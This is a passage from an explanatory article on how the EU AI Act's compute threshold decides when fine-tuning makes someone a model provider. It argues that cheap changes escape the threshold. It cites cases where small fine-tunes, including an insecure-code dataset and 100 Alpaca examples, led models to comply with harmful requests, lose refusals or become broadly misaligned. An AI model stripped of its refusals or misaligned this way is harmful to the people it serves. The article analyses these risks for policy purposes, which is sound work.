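The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The Commission still bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The FAQ also confirms that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and intends to use its formal powers when those fail.

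The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a model complies after a modification below the threshold. The original provider may not know about the fine-tune, and the person who made it may have no duties as a model provider.

That person may still have other duties. A company that builds the model into a product can be the provider of an AI system, and the Act sets separate requirements for that role. It is less clear who counts as the modifier when a model is fine-tuned through an online service. The Commission notes that control of the weights may help determine this, and the company running the service usually keeps the weights.

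### Why a compute threshold misses cheap changes

The European Commission reasons that training compute is usually proportional to the number of parameters *N* multiplied by the amount of training data *D*. Fine-tuning the same model leaves *N* unchanged, so the comparison reduces to the amount of data:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{N D_{\text{new}}}{N D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

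For a model trained on 7.1 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold is equivalent to about 2.4 trillion tokens. The insecure code dataset has 6,000 examples. If each is 500 tokens long, one pass uses 3 million tokens, about 1/800,000 of the threshold. The 100 Alpaca examples that made a Llama model comply with three quarters of harmful requests would fall even further below it. Training a LoRA reduces the computation slightly more.

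Compute also doesn't measure what the examples teach. Drake and Eberstadt's good and bad medical advice required about the same amount of training, but only the bad advice caused broad misalignment. Compute doesn't measure how strongly each example changes the weights either, and a developer can increase that effect by raising the learning rate without adding training steps.

The threshold is useful because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas two reasonable benchmarks can give conflicting safety scores for the same model. The Commission also wants to avoid burdening everyone who makes a minor change. It acknowledges that few current modifications reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

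The Commission's justification is less convincing for safety. It argues that the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change that risk. This implies that the effects of smaller modifications are easier to foresee, but the experiments on harmless data suggest otherwise. Fine-tuning on the same coding examples barely affected refusals in one model and removed most of them in another.

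The legal test is whether the model has changed significantly, and compute is only an indicator of that, so the Commission could in principle decide that a fine-tune that used little compute had made someone a provider. But it would need evidence that the model's behaviour had changed, and the guidelines don't require modifiers below the compute threshold to collect any. A rule based on behaviour could require modifiers to repeat the base model's published safety tests and report any large drop in scores. Running a few thousand test prompts would cost little for most small fine-tunes, but someone would still have to decide which tests count and how large a drop is acceptable.
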